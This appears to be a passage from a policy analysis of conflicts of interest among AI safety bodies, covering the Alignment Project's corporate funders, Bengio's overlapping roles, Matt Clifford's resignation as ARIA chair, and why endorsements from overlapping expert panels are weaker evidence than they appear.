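Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all help fund the Alignment Project. All three also reviewed the Report, had staff who contributed to the Consensus, and signed the Code. AISI shares the grant programme with these companies and also tests frontier models, so it may have to criticise their products.

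There was little sign in autumn 2026 that this money had made AISI more lenient. In its October investigation, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved worse than any other model it compared. Paying into the fund also did not commit Anthropic to cooperating. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. It may have declined because the White House had asked developers to hold back new models.

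The AI Security Institute announced a grant from the Project to LawZero, whose founder, Bengio, is also one of the Project's expert advisers. The Institute says these advisers "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund, so Bengio advised a programme that later funded his own organisation.

Bengio advised the Project on research topics, but a separate panel and board chose the winners. LawZero could well have won on merit, since it proposed an unusual approach and had one of the world's best-known AI researchers behind it. But AISI's announcement does not mention Bengio's advisory role or describe any step to keep him out of the decision.

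The credits don't always show the connection. Bengio's entry in the Report lists LawZero among his affiliations, but his entry in the Consensus lists only Mila, and AISI's page of advisers lists Mila and his university.

The missing affiliation matters in the Consensus because its policy page recommends research on the kind of guardrail LawZero is trying to build, an AI system that does not act on its own. Bengio sat on the steering committee, and Sam Ramadori of LawZero was a contributor. The idea is much older than LawZero, and other contributors may have proposed it. But an official who saw that the Consensus recommended the approach and that AISI had funded it might count these as two independent endorsements, without realising that Bengio had a role in both bodies and an interest in the result.

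Schmidt Sciences, which backs the Alignment Project, has separately funded safety research by two of the Project's advisers, Bengio and Zico Kolter. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, before the company became one of the Project's largest donors. So few organisations pay for alignment research that experienced advisers with no ties to any of them would be hard to find.

### The ARIA chair who joined Anthropic

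The clearest public dispute about such ties concerned ARIA, the British research agency that helps fund the Alignment Project. Matt Clifford had chaired ARIA since 2022 and also advised the prime minister on AI. On 2 September 2026 the public learned that he was joining Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America, The Stack reported. He planned to remain ARIA's chair.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" because ARIA spends public money on research, much of which involves AI. She asked how the government had assessed the conflict and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious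 to manage by having Clifford leave the room.

Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September, saying he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that Onwurah welcomed the decision but said that "important questions remain". A second committee wrote to ministers the same day. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne asked ministers to publish the assessment and the advice behind it.

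The government's answer to Onwurah came from the science minister, McDonald (2026), on 18 September. Officials had known of Clifford's plans since 31 July. They assessed them under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and in August they agreed measures that would have let him stay. After he resigned, the government kept him on until 6 November under a further set of rules:

- He had to withdraw from decisions that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.
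- He could not use information from ARIA to Anthropic's advantage.
- ARIA and Anthropic could agree no partnerships during the transition.
- ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the rules.

McDonald also ordered a review of how the department handles conflicts of interest. In his letter, he describes the measures but does not include the original assessment or answer Onwurah's question about when a conflict becomes too serious for recusal to resolve. He left her questions about AI safety, including whether voluntary commitments were still enough, to the AI minister.

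Outsiders would struggle to check whether ARIA followed the rules. Parliament exempted the agency from the freedom of information law, as a peer noted in a 2025 debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *ARIA*. ARIA publishes annual reports and quarterly disclosures, but a journalist can't use the law to obtain minutes that would show whether Clifford left a meeting when he should have.

Nothing in the letters suggests that Clifford influenced an Alignment Project grant. AISI announced the awards in February, more than five months before officials learned of his new job. The episode does show how the safeguards worked. Officials applied a published code and concluded that he could stay, and he gave up the post only after the arrangement became public.

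### What the safeguards cover

The Report has the most reviewers from outside the group. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Most of those governments have no part in AISI or Mila, but their nominees can only advise.

The Report's asterisks are less helpful here because they mark only work from for-profit companies. A paper from AISI, which helps to run the Report, gets no mark, and neither would one from LawZero or Bengio's laboratory, even though readers might most want a warning about the Report's ties when it cites these papers.

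Disclosure mostly consists of naming each person's employer. The credits in the Report and the Consensus contain no statements about grants, shareholdings or consultancy work. The Carnegie report discloses slightly more, because its footnotes name the new employers of people who changed jobs after finishing their work. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011 that requires its authors to declare relevant interests.

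The Alignment Project has the most detailed rules. Besides keeping research sponsors off the final panel, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had reviewers consider conflicts of interest from the first stage and required applicants to declare money from other sources. But in its answers to applicants, AISI did not explain what counts as a conflict or what should happen when an adviser's organisation applies. It also said that limits on publishing results would depend partly on who was paying. Grantees would want to know those limits in advance, in case their findings embarrassed a funder.

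Each of these safeguards applies to only one document or fund, so an official would have to compare the lists herself to learn that the chair of the Report also advises the Alignment Project and helped steer the Consensus.

### When two endorsements count as one

Some overlap is unavoidable because few people understand both the technical research and how governments write rules. If the Report, the Consensus and the Code had shared no experts, at least one of them would probably have had weaker authors. Much of the overlap is also useful, since shared authors can keep terms consistent and tell officials about a new result in weeks, while a paper might take months to reach them through formal review.

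When panels share members and sources, agreement between their documents is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an official thinks a new method of checking AI reviewers has an even chance of being sound, and that expert panels endorse 80% of sound methods and 20% of unsound ones. One endorsement should raise her confidence to 80%, and a second from an independent panel should raise it to 94%. If the second panel has the same members and relies on the same papers, its endorsement adds almost no evidence, and her confidence should stay near 80%.

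The Report and the Consensus fall between these extremes. Most contributors worked on only one of them, but several people helped lead both. The Consensus also drew on the Report in its planning and was meant to complement it, so an official should not treat the Consensus as a second opinion.

Besides the brief treatment of debate, there is other evidence that the group does more than promote its own ideas. The 2026 Consensus was less positive about nested oversight than before, even though Max Tegmark, who had co-written the main study, was on its steering committee. Critics also worked on the Report. Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, and the two have argued at length that AI should be treated as a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly.

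Including critics doesn't show that they influenced the Report. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, and the Report could do the same. Readers could then compare how often the writers accepted suggestions from people with and without ties to AISI, Mila or the companies. A lower acceptance rate for outsiders would be a reason to look closer, although their suggestions might also be less informed.

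AISI could publish similar figures for the Alignment Project. If applicants who had already worked with AISI, its advisers or its funders did far better than the rest, the reason might be their skill. Reviewers could check this by scoring a sample of proposals again without seeing the names.

The Project also provides a slower test of how open the group is to outsiders. It recruited people from outside the field, such as the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who worked on none of the four documents. If these recruits produce good results and the next editions of the Report and the Consensus leave those results out, the group will look more closed than its contributor lists suggest.
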